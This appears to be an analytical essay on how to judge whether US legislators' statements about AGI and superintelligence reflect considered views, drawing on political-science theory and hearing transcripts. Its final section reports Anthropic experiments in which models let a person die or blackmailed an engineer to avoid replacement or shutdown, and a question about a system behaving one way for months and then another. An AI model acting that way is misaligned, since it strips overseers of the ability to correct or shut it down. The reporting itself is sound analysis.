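# Do legislators' public statements about AGI and superintelligence reflect considered views? Measuring what policy-makers know about advanced AI

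## What awareness of advanced AI means, and what makes a view considered

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of debate in the US Congress in 2023, after ChatGPT made the technology familiar to the public. Most of that debate concerns issues such as jobs, privacy and faked images. A smaller part concerns systems at least as capable as people, and the chance that they could escape human control or even end human life. Members of both parties now speak about this, but outsiders can't easily tell how much those members know about it.

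Two legislators who both seem aware of advanced AI can fear different things, as remarks from a June 2025 hearing on AI and China show. Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told the witnesses that their testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its own systems, the United States included, might give rise to "an independent AGI or ASI actor". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter issue from the same week, quoted both remarks as signs that Congress was beginning to grasp the subject, but it cut Johnson's short. In the official transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he adds almost immediately, "We have got to win", and then asks whether it is risky to put American computing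 power in other countries. Johnson feared losing a race to China, while Tokuda feared that somebody, quite possibly the winner, would lose control of the AI. A legislator with Johnson's fear has good reason to build power stations and to worry that safety work takes time, as he did later in his questioning, whereas one who shares Tokuda's has reason to want the safety work done first.

When a legislator talks about superintelligence or extinction, does the statement reflect a considered view, and what evidence would show that it does?

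### The terms, and how legislators use them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all of them. Loss of control means people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

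Legislators often use AGI and superintelligence interchangeably. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention". This definition includes superintelligence and also requires independent action, which is a different property from intelligence. *What Washington Says About AGI*, which used a language model to search for every member's statements on AI, reports that Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, has likewise described AGI as "human-level or greater machine cognition".

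Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, instead defines superintelligence by whether humans can control it. In remarks that Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* transcribes, he says it is AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". That definition would include a fairly unintelligent program that nobody could switch off and exclude a highly intelligent one that obeyed every instruction. The definition matters for legislation because Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence. A September 2026 statement from Sanders's office describes the target as "systems that humanity cannot fully control", without mentioning how intelligent those systems are.

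Legislators can also use the word "superintelligence" for a prize or a danger. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, called the contest with China a race for artificial superintelligence and predicted that the first country to build it would probably be the superpower of the century. That prediction assumes the winner keeps control of what it has built. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, disputed this assumption in letters to three Chinese AI companies in September 2026. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) quotes him as writing that neither country wins "if humans lose control of this technology". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies on AI policy, had already described two races with China in written testimony to members (Beall, 2025): a familiar one for commercial, military and political advantage, and an unprecedented one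 toward superintelligence. A member who understands this distinction can want to win the first race and still fear the second.

Even the word "existential" is an unreliable marker. In the same testimony, Beall wrote that headlines about the race with China had woken people to an "existential challenge", but when he read the line at the hearing he said "strategic" instead. Sorting statements by vocabulary will group together people who mean different things. Reading for what the speaker thinks will go wrong, and who would be to blame, is slower but much more reliable.

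### Five levels of awareness

Calling a member "aware" of advanced AI can mean at least five things. The table lists each one, with an invented example of a member who has reached that level of awareness but lacks another.

| Level | What it takes | An invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard the claim | The member has met the warning that advanced AI could escape control or cause extinction | A senator quotes a famous scientist's warning in a speech and thinks it is about unemployment |
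| Can state it correctly | The member can explain the claim in terms that people who hold it would accept | A former engineer explains the argument faultlessly at a town hall and considers it wrong |
| Believes it plausible | The member gives the claim a real chance of being true | A representative trusts a worried colleague, shares the worry, and cannot say how the disaster would come about |
| Ranks it above other business | The member gives it time and staff that other matters would otherwise get | A committee chair spends most of the week on AI, likes none of the proposals on offer and introduces nothing |
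| Acts on it | The member takes part in legislation or oversight aimed at it | A first-term member signs on to a bill about extinction risk as a favour to its author and has not read it |

These are levels only in a loose sense, because a member can skip some. In every field of policy, members commonly believe claims they don't understand and act without much belief. A member can also rationally believe a claim and give it low priority. For example, a representative who thinks there is a five per cent chance of catastrophe in fifteen years will spend this week dealing with last week's flood in their district.

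One of the first big hearings on advanced AI showed the gap between having heard a claim and being able to state it. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, read out to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Altman's own earlier sentence that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest nightmare, according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, remarked that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was. Blumenthal may have been easing Altman into an outlandish-sounding topic, and one exchange cannot settle what he understood. But a count of senators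 who had quoted an extinction warning would have included him, even though his remark about jobs suggests he had not yet taken in what the warning said.

Legislators can worry about AI in general without having advanced AI in mind. At a roundtable for House members in April 2026, according to an account posted by Rep. Min's office, one member worried about federal workers feeding sensitive data to chatbots and another about pornographic images made from real people's likenesses. A third feared that an AI system might refuse, on moral grounds, to let US forces take lethal action, and a fourth raised energy use and the climate. These are all real policy questions, but only the third is close to a concern about losing control of AI, and that member was worried about a system being too scrupulous. Far fewer members engage with AGI specifically. *What Washington Says About AGI* found that roughly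 20 take it seriously.

### Four tests of a considered view

The levels describe where a member stands, but not how the member got there or whether they would keep that position when asked a hard question or when the news changed. From here on, a considered view means one that passes four tests: comprehension, reasons, stability and influence on choices.

Comprehension, which is a matter of degree, means understanding a claim well enough to distinguish it from similar ones. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, does this well in his office's material on his bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. The material separates AI as a tool that people can use for good or bad from AI as a "creature" with its own objectives, and limits the bill to the latter. This is the loss-of-control claim, clearly distinguished from worries about hackers or China. The same text also speaks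 of AI becoming self-aware, which is a weaker point because a system could pursue a harmful objective without any inner life.

Many statements reveal too little to apply this test. When the September 2026 warnings from Anthropic researchers reached Congress, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, posted that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously" (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. Either of them may understand the argument thoroughly, but a one-sentence post is too short to show it, so a careful observer would record "unknown" rather than "aware".

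The test of reasons concerns why the member holds the view and how he or she would answer someone who disagreed. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, argues that evolution has produced many living things that survive by deceiving others, and that AI algorithms are under comparable pressure. Potomac Officers Club's *Physicist Lawmaker* reports him saying that language models already show behaviour "that looks like deceptive behavior". An opponent could deny that training resembles natural selection, or question whether the observed behaviour is deception at all. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, argues instead that if serious scientists put the chance of human extinction at even one in a thousand, the stakes are too large to ignore. He does not need a theory of how AI would cause extinction, but he does need a reason to trust the scientists'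 number and an answer to the objection that the same argument applies to many other unlikely disasters.

The test of stability is whether a member still holds a view after it stops being popular. Members who change their minds can still pass if they can explain why. Foster has said that he became much more worried over about five years, and he explains the change with an analogy to evolution. Consistency is weak evidence of a considered view on its own, because a member can also repeat a slogan consistently.

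Influence on choices is the hardest of the four criteria to satisfy by talking. A member's view meets this criterion if it affects what they sponsor, vote for, assign staff to or give up. Most choices have several possible motives, so the best evidence comes from choices for which the view is the most likely explanation.

None of the four tests measures whether the member is worried. A member who has studied the extinction warnings and rejects them can pass all four, but repeating the warnings without understanding them means failing the comprehension test. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is probably the closest Congress has to an informed sceptic. He did graduate research on AI long before ChatGPT. The Press Herald reports that he has said many times that the biggest risk is not "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes". He is more concerned about data privacy,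 antitrust problems and AI's power to influence people's behaviour. He was still making the point in November 2024, when he told the interviewer for WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024) that science fiction had distorted the public's fears.

Obernolte shows strong comprehension and stability, but his reasons are less complete. Tracing a fear to the cinema explains why people have it but not whether it is justified, and researchers' worries about loss of control do not depend on robots being evil. He has a substantial record on choices. In July 2026 he sponsored H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from the largest developers. A sceptic about robot armies can consistently write such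 a bill, since catastrophes include attacks that people carry out with AI's help. He may also have grown more worried, or he may chiefly want one national standard in place of many state laws, which the bill would also provide.

Sceptical views can be as poorly considered as alarmed ones. An unnamed senior House Democrat told Solender "I think he's wrong" about the researcher behind the September warning, and added that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker favoured a special committee on AI because it "would be a waste" to have staff learn the subject at length when such a panel could do the work. Leaving technical subjects to specialist panels is sensible, and Congress could hardly run without it, but this member had reached a conclusion before the panel existed, based on how the people giving the warnings sounded.

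### How Congress works, in outline

Congress has 535 voting members, 435 in the House of Representatives and 100 in the Senate. A bill normally becomes law only if both chambers pass it in identical form and the president signs it. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate.

Each member employs a personal staff, who follow dozens of subjects, draft speeches and posts, and advise on votes. Committees have their own staff, usually with more expertise, who answer to the committee's chair or to its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Staff often start with little guidance. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional aides, told Transformer for *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that aides come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no other direction. Congress once had its own body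 to advise it on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote some 750 reports over 23 years before it was abolished in the 1990s. A team of more than 100 people at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, now does part of its work.

At a hearing, witnesses submit written testimony and then take questions from the committee, with each House member usually getting five minutes. Aides commonly prepare those questions, and recently some have used AI to help. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses and to help write members' questions. Because a well-informed question may come from an aide or an AI system, a member's unscripted follow-up is better evidence of what the member knows.

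The member who introduces a bill is its sponsor, and others who sign on in support are cosponsors. Sponsoring a serious bill takes months of an office's time, while cosponsoring can take a minute. Original cosponsors, who join on the day the bill is introduced, have often helped draft it. The FRONTIER Act had five, and the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists members of both parties.

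Most bills go no further than that. Committee chairs decide which ones get a hearing and a committee vote, and the leaders of the majority party, especially the Speaker in the House, decide what reaches the floor. In the week of the September 2026 warnings, the House had four working days left before the November election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow data-centre bill, and Solender reported that he had given no sign of a broader push to regulate AI. Rank-and-file members who wanted more could write bills, sign letters and ask questions. Because whether a law passes depends far more on the leaders, those choices, along with how members use their staff, are the ones to examine when judging what an individual member believes.

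## Why politicians speak, and what a statement can reveal about belief

The public knows legislators mostly through what they say, but legislators often speak for reasons that have little to do with their beliefs. Political scientists and economists developed theories of such speech long before AI became a political subject. These theories predict when a legislator's statements about AGI will reveal a belief and when they will reveal only what the legislator thinks an audience wants to hear.

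### Position-taking

Mayhew's *Congress*, a 1974 book about how the wish for re-election shapes members' behaviour, divides their electoral work into advertising, credit claiming and position-taking. Advertising spreads the member's name with little mention of issues. Credit claiming means persuading people that the member personally obtained something for them, such as a dam. Position-taking means publicly stating a judgement on something that voters or other political actors care about. A member who takes a position is "a speaker rather than a doer", and gains from the statement whether or not any policy follows.

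Members of Congress find it hard to claim credit on large national questions, because voters can't easily tell which of 535 people was responsible and sensibly doubt anyone who claims the credit. Preventing an AI catastrophe is an extreme case, since nobody could show that one member had prevented it, or even that it would otherwise have happened. If Mayhew is right, members will therefore talk a great deal about AGI and work on it much less, even when they mean what they say.

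It also predicts how members will phrase their statements. They make forceful declarations when voters agree with one another, and look for wording that nobody could object to when voters are divided or unsure. On Vietnam in the late 1960s, this meant calling for peace with honour as soon as the national interest allowed. A similar statement about AI would be that America must lead the world in AI and do so safely, which doesn't commit the speaker to either aim if the two conflict.

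Most members do best to keep their old positions, but Mayhew thought that those close to losing their seats had reason to gamble on new ones. Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, who was at risk of losing his seat, took up hunger as an issue in 1969. Senator Joseph McCarthy, afraid of defeat in 1952, looked for an issue and chose Communism. A vulnerable member who warns early about superintelligence may likewise be testing an issue. The same warning is better evidence of belief when it comes from someone with a safe seat, no plans for higher office and voters who weren't asking about AI.

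Mayhew counts the introduction of most bills as position-taking too. One House member told an interviewer that he introduced about sixty a year, and liked being able to say, when pressed, that he had tried. Cosponsoring takes even less effort. In early 1973, 76 senators backed a measure to block trade concessions to the Soviet Union until it let Jews emigrate without high exit fees. One senator explained that signing offended nobody, whereas refusing might offend some Jewish voters at home. Supporting a bill to prevent human extinction has the same attraction, at least until a powerful group opposes it.

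### Cheap talk

Listeners know that politicians have these motives and can discount what they hear. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models mathematically how much information survives this discounting. A speaker who knows something sends a message to a listener who doesn't, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. Such messages are called "cheap talk" because the speaker faces no direct penalty for sending one rather than another.

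Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the logic with a job applicant, Sally, who knows how able she is, and an employer who does not. Suppose Sally would enjoy a demanding job if she were able and hate it otherwise. She will then tell the truth, and the employer can believe her, even though she faces no direct penalty for lying. If she wants the demanding job regardless, because it pays better, she will always claim to be able, and the employer will learn nothing. Sally may also want to exaggerate only a little, because she does not want a job she cannot handle. Sobel and Crawford proved that she can still convey some information in that case, provided she is vague.

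An example with invented numbers shows why vagueness helps. Suppose that members' worry about losing control of AI runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally common. A campaign group wants to match its support for each member to that member's true worry, and each member wants to seem 0.1 more worried than they are. For both sides, the loss grows with the square of the error, so large errors matter much more than small ones. Exact claims can't work, because a member at 0.5 would claim 0.6, the group would learn to subtract 0.1, and the member would start claiming 0.7.

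Members can convey some information with two rough messages, "mildly worried" and "very worried". The group takes the first to mean 0.15 on average and the second to mean 0.65. A member whose true level is 0.3 would like to seem to be at 0.4, halfway between those averages, and so has no preference between the two messages. Everyone below 0.3 prefers the mild message and everyone above it prefers the strong one, which makes the group's averages correct. If members want to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the group learns nothing from either message.

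For AGI, the model predicts that members with very different levels of concern will give the same strong warnings, as members at 0.35 and 0.95 do in the example. It also predicts that statements will reveal more when speaker and listener want similar outcomes. A member has much more to gain from exaggerating when competing for airtime on television than when asking a scientist for advice in private.

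People seem to be somewhat more honest than the theory predicts. In the laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006), messages became less informative as the two sides' interests diverged, as predicted, but remained more informative than the model allows. Politicians have more practice at strategic communication than most experimental subjects, so the extra honesty may not fully carry over to them.

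*Cheap Talk*, an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, notes that listeners learn more from longer exchanges and from consulting additional experts, which favours a long interview over a single post. Kartik's (2003) *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* models speakers who can send both a message that is easy to falsify and one that is harder to falsify. An unscripted technical explanation resembles the second kind, because a legislator who hasn't learned the subject risks getting it wrong in public.

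### Hiding a belief, or borrowing one

Members can also keep quiet about what they believe. In an interview for Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence*, the economist Timur Kuran defined preference falsification as misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. The same pressure can lead people to misrepresent what they think is true.

A member who privately fears superintelligence has several reasons to say nothing. The subject sounds like science fiction, and colleagues may think less of anyone who raises it, as an unnamed senior Democrat who doubted the September 2026 warnings did. Donors with money in AI may object. The member's party may have decided to prioritize building AI quickly. A member without this fear may have reasons to express it anyway, because voters are anxious about AI, reporters like frightening predictions, and mentioning superintelligence makes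 a speech about China sound more urgent.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, modelled how people choose a public position to explain why revolutions such as Iran's surprised almost everyone. In the model, each person weighs two benefits: reputation, which grows with the number of people who openly take the same side, and integrity, which shrinks as the public position moves away from the private one. People who side with neither party gain no reputation, because Kuran assumes that parties deal harshly with rebels.

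In a simple version, let *S* be the share of colleagues who openly voice a worry and *x* the strength of a member's private conviction, from 0 to 1. Speaking up is worth *S* + *x* to the member, and staying silent is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). The member therefore speaks when *x* is greater than 1 − *S*, that is, when conviction exceeds the share of colleagues who are silent.

In a committee of ten, again with invented numbers, four members have convictions of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, five are at 0.2, and one worried member is about to retire. At first everyone is silent. Then the retiring member, with no reputation left to protect, speaks out. The silent share drops to 0.9, so the member at 0.95 speaks. That lowers it to 0.8, so the member at 0.85 speaks too. This continues until half the committee is openly worried, though nobody has changed their mind.

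The process can also lead people to say more than they believe. If the silent share somehow fell to 0.1, the five members at 0.2 would start issuing warnings too. A sudden rise in the number of members talking about superintelligence could therefore happen because members changed their minds, because they began to voice worries they already had, or because they joined in without any particular worry.

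Kuran's model fits Congress imperfectly because it describes citizens who each have too little influence to affect the outcome, and it leaves out any wish to do so. A committee chair does affect outcomes, and might speak even if it hurt them personally, because a speech could change the policy.

### Opinions invented when asked

Someone can also sincerely give an opinion on AGI that they formed only seconds earlier. The political scientist Philip Converse found signs of this in surveys in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side both times, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had picked a side at random. Answers to one abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, fitted a model in which some people held firm views and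 everyone else answered at random.

Later researchers asked people about policies that don't exist. In *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) found that a significant minority of the British public gave opinions on them. People who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to do so, and people who knew more about politics were less likely. According to Sturgis and Smith, respondents worked out what the question probably meant, then answered in line with their party loyalties and whatever was in the news.

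Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) suggest that such an answer may be a valid opinion about something more general. For example, a legislator who is unexpectedly asked about self-improving AI may express a real opinion about Silicon Valley rather than about the technology.

Converse thought politicians' views were much more stable than the public's. He estimated that eighteen congressmen in twenty would take the same position after two years. Views on different domestic issues were also much more closely associated among 1958 congressional candidates than among the public, averaging 0.53 against 0.23, where 1 is a perfect association. But the parties had argued over those issues for years. AGI is new, and many members have a strong interest in politics but know little about AI. Sturgis and Smith's results suggest that people with this combination are the most likely to invent opinions.

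An observer can check for invented opinions by asking again some months later in different words, or by looking at whether the opinion connects to the person's other views. Someone who really thinks AI could escape human control should have some idea of who ought to be able to switch it off, and should care whether companies test for loss of control.

### How far a statement should change an observer's mind

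Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can express these arguments in numbers. The key quantity is how much more often members with a considered view make a given statement than members without one. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 legislators hold a considered view of advanced AI. Of those 100, 60% would issue a general warning about it, and 30% would ask a precise, unprompted question about AI automating AI research. Of the other 900, 20% would issue the warning and only 2% would ask the question. The worry behind the question is that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI, and that progress will then be too fast for the people supervising it.

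| What the observer sees | Members with a considered view | Members without one | Chance that such a member has a considered view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general warning | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| No general warning | 40 | 720 | about 5% |
| A precise, unprompted question | 30 | 18 | about 63% |
| No such question | 70 | 882 | about 7% |

Of the 240 members who issue a warning, 60 are informed, so the warning raises the probability that a member is informed from 10% to 25%. A member who gives one is still probably repeating what others have said. The question raises the probability to about 63%, mainly because few uninformed members would think to ask it.

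The absence of a warning lowers the probability that a member has a considered view only from 10% to about 5%, because 40 of the 100 members with such a view give no warning. Some of those 40 may be sceptics, and others may be hiding their concern.

The answers depend heavily on the starting figures. For a member with a technical background, an observer might reasonably start with a 30% probability that the member has a considered view, and the same general warning would raise it to 56%. During a public alarm, when warnings are fashionable, perhaps 90% of members with a considered view would issue one, but so might 60% of the rest. A warning would then raise a starting probability of 10% to only about 14%.

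The value of a precise question depends on the kind of hearing in which the member asks it. Ban, Park and You argue in *Hearings on the Hill*, using records of 74,077 congressional hearings from 1961 to 2018, that committees use hearings both to gather information and to pursue partisan goals. When committees were still exploring a subject, they turned more to witnesses who offer checkable claims about policy than when they already had a bill to promote. Testimony also contained fewer such claims as committees became more polarised. A precise question at an exploratory hearing is therefore more likely to be a request for an answer than an attempt to send a political message.

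### Sincere strategy and binding words

A statement can be both politically useful and sincere. Sally tells the truth in the first version of her story because it serves her interests. A member who fears AI, and whose voters fear it too, has good reason to say so. Mayhew gives the example of Representative Edward Roybal of California, who might make a patriotic speech to veterans and an anti-war speech to young Chicanos on the same day. Roybal said "I just approach different people differently" and denied any inconsistency, since even his patriotic speech mentioned the need to prevent more wars.

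The objection is right, and the Bayes example already allows for it. If members with and without a considered view share a motive for issuing warnings, a warning is weaker evidence of such a view. A warning would be evidence against a considered view only if members without one issued warnings more often than members with one. When a member talks about China to defence contractors and about extinction to students, it helps to ask whether both speeches could come from one coherent view, as Roybal said his did.

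Speaking about an issue may also change what a politician believes, a possibility Kuran's model omits because it treats private views as fixed. A member who warns about superintelligence for the publicity may then have to answer questions about it, meet researchers and hire someone who understands it. After a surprisingly narrow win in 1962, Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington set out to build a reputation in consumer affairs. According to the account Mayhew cites, he became a national leader on the subject, with an energetic and innovative staff. His initial electoral motive was a poor guide to how seriously he would later take the work. Observers should therefore note when each statement was made, since a 2023 speech may reveal little about what a member believed in 2023 but still be the start of a considered view.

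A public statement can also commit a speaker whose beliefs have not changed. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) analyses leaders who commit themselves by making threats or promises that their domestic audiences would punish them for abandoning. In the model, leaders never bluff with such signals. This result depends on an audience that notices a broken promise and cares about it. Few voters could tell whether a member had broken a promise to "take AI risk seriously", so that promise does not bind the member. Voters could much more easily check a promise to vote against any AI bill that does not require independent testing.

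### What would count as a costly signal

A costly signal is an act that someone without the belief would be less willing to perform. Fearon contrasted tied hands with sunk costs, which leaders incur at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added instalment costs, which are incurred over time, and reducible costs, which are incurred at the outset but can be partly recovered later. In Quek's experiments, all four made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied the four mechanisms to AI policy, citing examples such as public commitments to test models and continuing verification of AI systems. The legislative examples in the table are invented.

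| Mechanism | What a legislator might do | Why someone without the belief might do it too |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Spend months studying how AI systems work before the subject is popular | Curiosity, or plans for a job in the industry |
| Tied hands | Promise voters in writing to oppose any AI bill without a named safeguard | The vote may never come |
| Instalment cost | Commit a subcommittee to regular hearings on loss of control | Hearings bring publicity |
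| Reducible cost | Give one of the office's few policy jobs to an AI specialist | The specialist can also handle privacy and broadband |

Effort alone is weak evidence of what a legislator believes about AI, because fear of China would explain a year spent on a bill restricting chip exports just as well as fear of losing control of AI. The most informative acts are those that the other motives would discourage, such as defying party leaders over a safety requirement, refusing money offered by AI companies, or pressing the subject when no reporter is interested. A member who campaigned on beating China and then backs a limit on American developers because their systems might escape control risks looking weak on the issue that got them elected.

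## What members say and ask in hearings

Some members of Congress use their five minutes with a witness to learn something, and others to make a point. Members have to respond to the witness's answers without a draft, which gives hearings one advantage over speeches and posts as evidence of what members think about advanced AI.

### Separating questions from display

In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), the political scientist Ju Yeon Park measured how much members use hearings to send political messages, which she calls grandstanding. Her data cover 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016, with just over a million statements by members.

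She began with 3,000 paragraphs from the transcripts and showed them in pairs to online workers, who picked the one with more grandstanding. She told them to count a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced a person or institution, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass a witness. She placed objective descriptions and questions meant to get facts or an expert's opinion at the other end of the scale. Of 387 volunteers, 169 passed the entry test. They made 30,000 comparisons, and each paragraph appeared in 20 of them.

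Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, turned these choices into scores using a model in which a worker picks the higher-scoring of two paragraphs with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*bd*)), where *d* is the gap between their scores and *b* is the worker's reliability. When the gap is 1, a worker with a reliability of 1 picks the higher-scoring paragraph 73% of the time, and a worker with a reliability of 0 picks it 50% of the time. Park then trained machine-learning models to predict the scores from the text and used the best combination of them to score every statement from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs held back for testing, the predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the workers' scores, so they captured about half of the variation.

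Park expected members to grandstand more when they have little power to make law, and her results support this. A given member scored about 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when the parties shared power, and 1.3 points higher under unified government, when one party holds both Congress and the presidency. Members who sat on both a foreign-affairs or security committee and another committee averaged 46.6 in the security hearings and 44.6 elsewhere.

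Scores also varied with the purpose of the hearing. Lewallen, Park and Theriault compared hearings on new problems, on proposed solutions such as bills, and on how existing policies were working. Problem hearings scored about 0.65 points above solution hearings and about 1.4 above hearings on existing policies. According to the paper's abstract (Policy Studies Journal, 2024), people define problems using ideology and simple indicators, but draw more on analysis and expertise when choosing solutions.

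By these findings, the June 2025 hearing on AI and China should have produced plenty of display. It concerned a foreign policy problem rather than a particular bill, the select committee that held it cannot pass legislation, and Democrats were in the minority under a unified government. However, Lewallen and colleagues found the lowest average scores in hearings on science and technology. All these differences are also small. Scores for single statements have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a gap of 0.65 points is detectable across thousands of statements but almost useless for judging one.

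Members have a reason to grandstand. In Park's later analysis, a member whose grandstanding score rose by 10 points tended to gain 0.7 percentage points more of the vote at the next election. Political action committees, which give money on behalf of organised interests, did not respond to grandstanding and gave more to members who were effective at passing bills. Both results are correlations, so something else may explain them.

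The grandstanding score measures style, which is a poor guide to how much a member understands. A member who politely asked what AGI stands for would score low, while one who had studied loss of control for years and said outright that companies should stop would score high, because taking a position counts as grandstanding.

### Measuring how well someone reasons

Two older scales come closer to measuring whether a view is considered. The psychologists Peter Suedfeld, Philip Tetlock and others developed the first, integrative complexity, which runs from 1 to 7. A passage scores 1 if the speaker recognises only one way of seeing the issue, 3 if they recognise at least two, 5 if they also explain how those views relate, and 7 if they fit them into a wider account. "AI must never escape our control" would score 1. "AI could cure diseases, but it could also escape our control" would score 3.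 To reach 5, a member would have to add something like "the independence that makes an AI system useful also makes it harder to stop".

A complex statement can still be wrong or insincere. Tetlock reported in 1981 that American presidents' policy statements became more complex after they took office. They may have learned from governing, or campaigning may have called for plainer speech.

Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index in 2003 for studying parliamentary debates. Coders identify a demand, meaning a claim about what somebody should do, and rate how well the speaker justifies it. They give a 0 for no reason, 1 for a reason with no stated link to the demand, 2 for one complete argument, and 3 for several. They also record other features, such as whether the speaker treats counterarguments with respect.

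At the June hearing, Krishnamoorthi demanded that no AI, American or Chinese, "be released until we know it is safe". That demand would probably score 1. He had just mentioned a report that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted a bunker before the company released AGI, which offers some reason for the demand, but he did not explain why a system might be unsafe. The index is also incomplete for hearings, because many of members' most revealing remarks there are questions, and a question may contain no demand to rate.

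### Five questions for coding a statement about AGI

A coding scheme for AGI can draw on all three measures and also code for whether the speaker understands the subject, which none of them covers. It applies to everything a member says about advanced AI in one hearing, including replies to witnesses.

- **Does the member use the term correctly?** Definitions of AGI vary, so any meaning that people in the field would recognise is enough.
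- **Does the member name a causal mechanism?** "AI could destroy us" names none. "AI could improve itself faster than anyone can check it" does.
- **Does the member admit a trade-off or uncertainty?** Saying that a safety rule would cost time counts, and so does saying that experts disagree.
- **Does the member follow up on the answer?** The follow-up has to depend on what the witness said. Moving to the next prepared question does not count.
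- **Does the member attach a policy?** A bill or a specific requirement is a yes, while a call for "guardrails" is at most a partial one.

Coders should keep the five answers separate, because a member can do well on one and badly on another in the same statement. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, did this when opening the hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). She said some experts expected "artificial general intelligence or the singularity" within a few years, while others thought it was decades away, if it was possible at all. She reported the disagreement fairly but treated AGI and the singularity as the same idea. The singularity usually means runaway technological progress, which AGI might or might not set off.

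### The hearing of 25 June 2025

Sixteen members attended the 100-minute June 2025 hearing, and fourteen spoke. The witnesses were Mark Beall, an AI lobbyist and former Pentagon official; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank. The table shows one defensible way to code five of the members, based on the official transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP.

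| Member | Term correct | Mechanism | Trade-off or uncertainty | Follow-up | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (D) | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Dunn (R) | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Johnson (R) | Not used | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tokuda (D) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No time | Partly |
| Moran (R) | Not used | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, which he described as showing the last of humankind fighting a "rogue AI army". The clip shows a disaster but not the steps that lead to it. He then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us at every turn". He may have meant that China would use AGI to spy on Americans or that AGI would do so on its own, so two careful coders could record different fears from the same sentence.

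In the same opening statement, he announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. This was the most concrete proposal about AGI that any member made that day, and a coder who stopped at the film clip would have missed it.

Krishnamoorthi came closer to describing a mechanism for losing control of AI when he questioned Clark. In an Anthropic experiment, an AI called Alex had learned that a man called Kyle wanted to replace it. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark to confirm that Alex had chosen to save itself and let Kyle die. Clark answered that researchers put models into extreme scenarios and that the models "sometimes" took such actions. "So the answer is yes", Krishnamoorthi said, and after Clark agreed he ended his questions. An AI system that resists being replaced is a real mechanism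 for losing control, but Krishnamoorthi brushed aside the qualification that listeners needed to judge how much to worry.

Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a similar experiment, in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. He confused the model's name with ChatGPT, stressed that it was only an experiment, and said he didn't pretend to be an expert. "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" he asked. Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this kind of safety research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a system could act one way for six months and then another.

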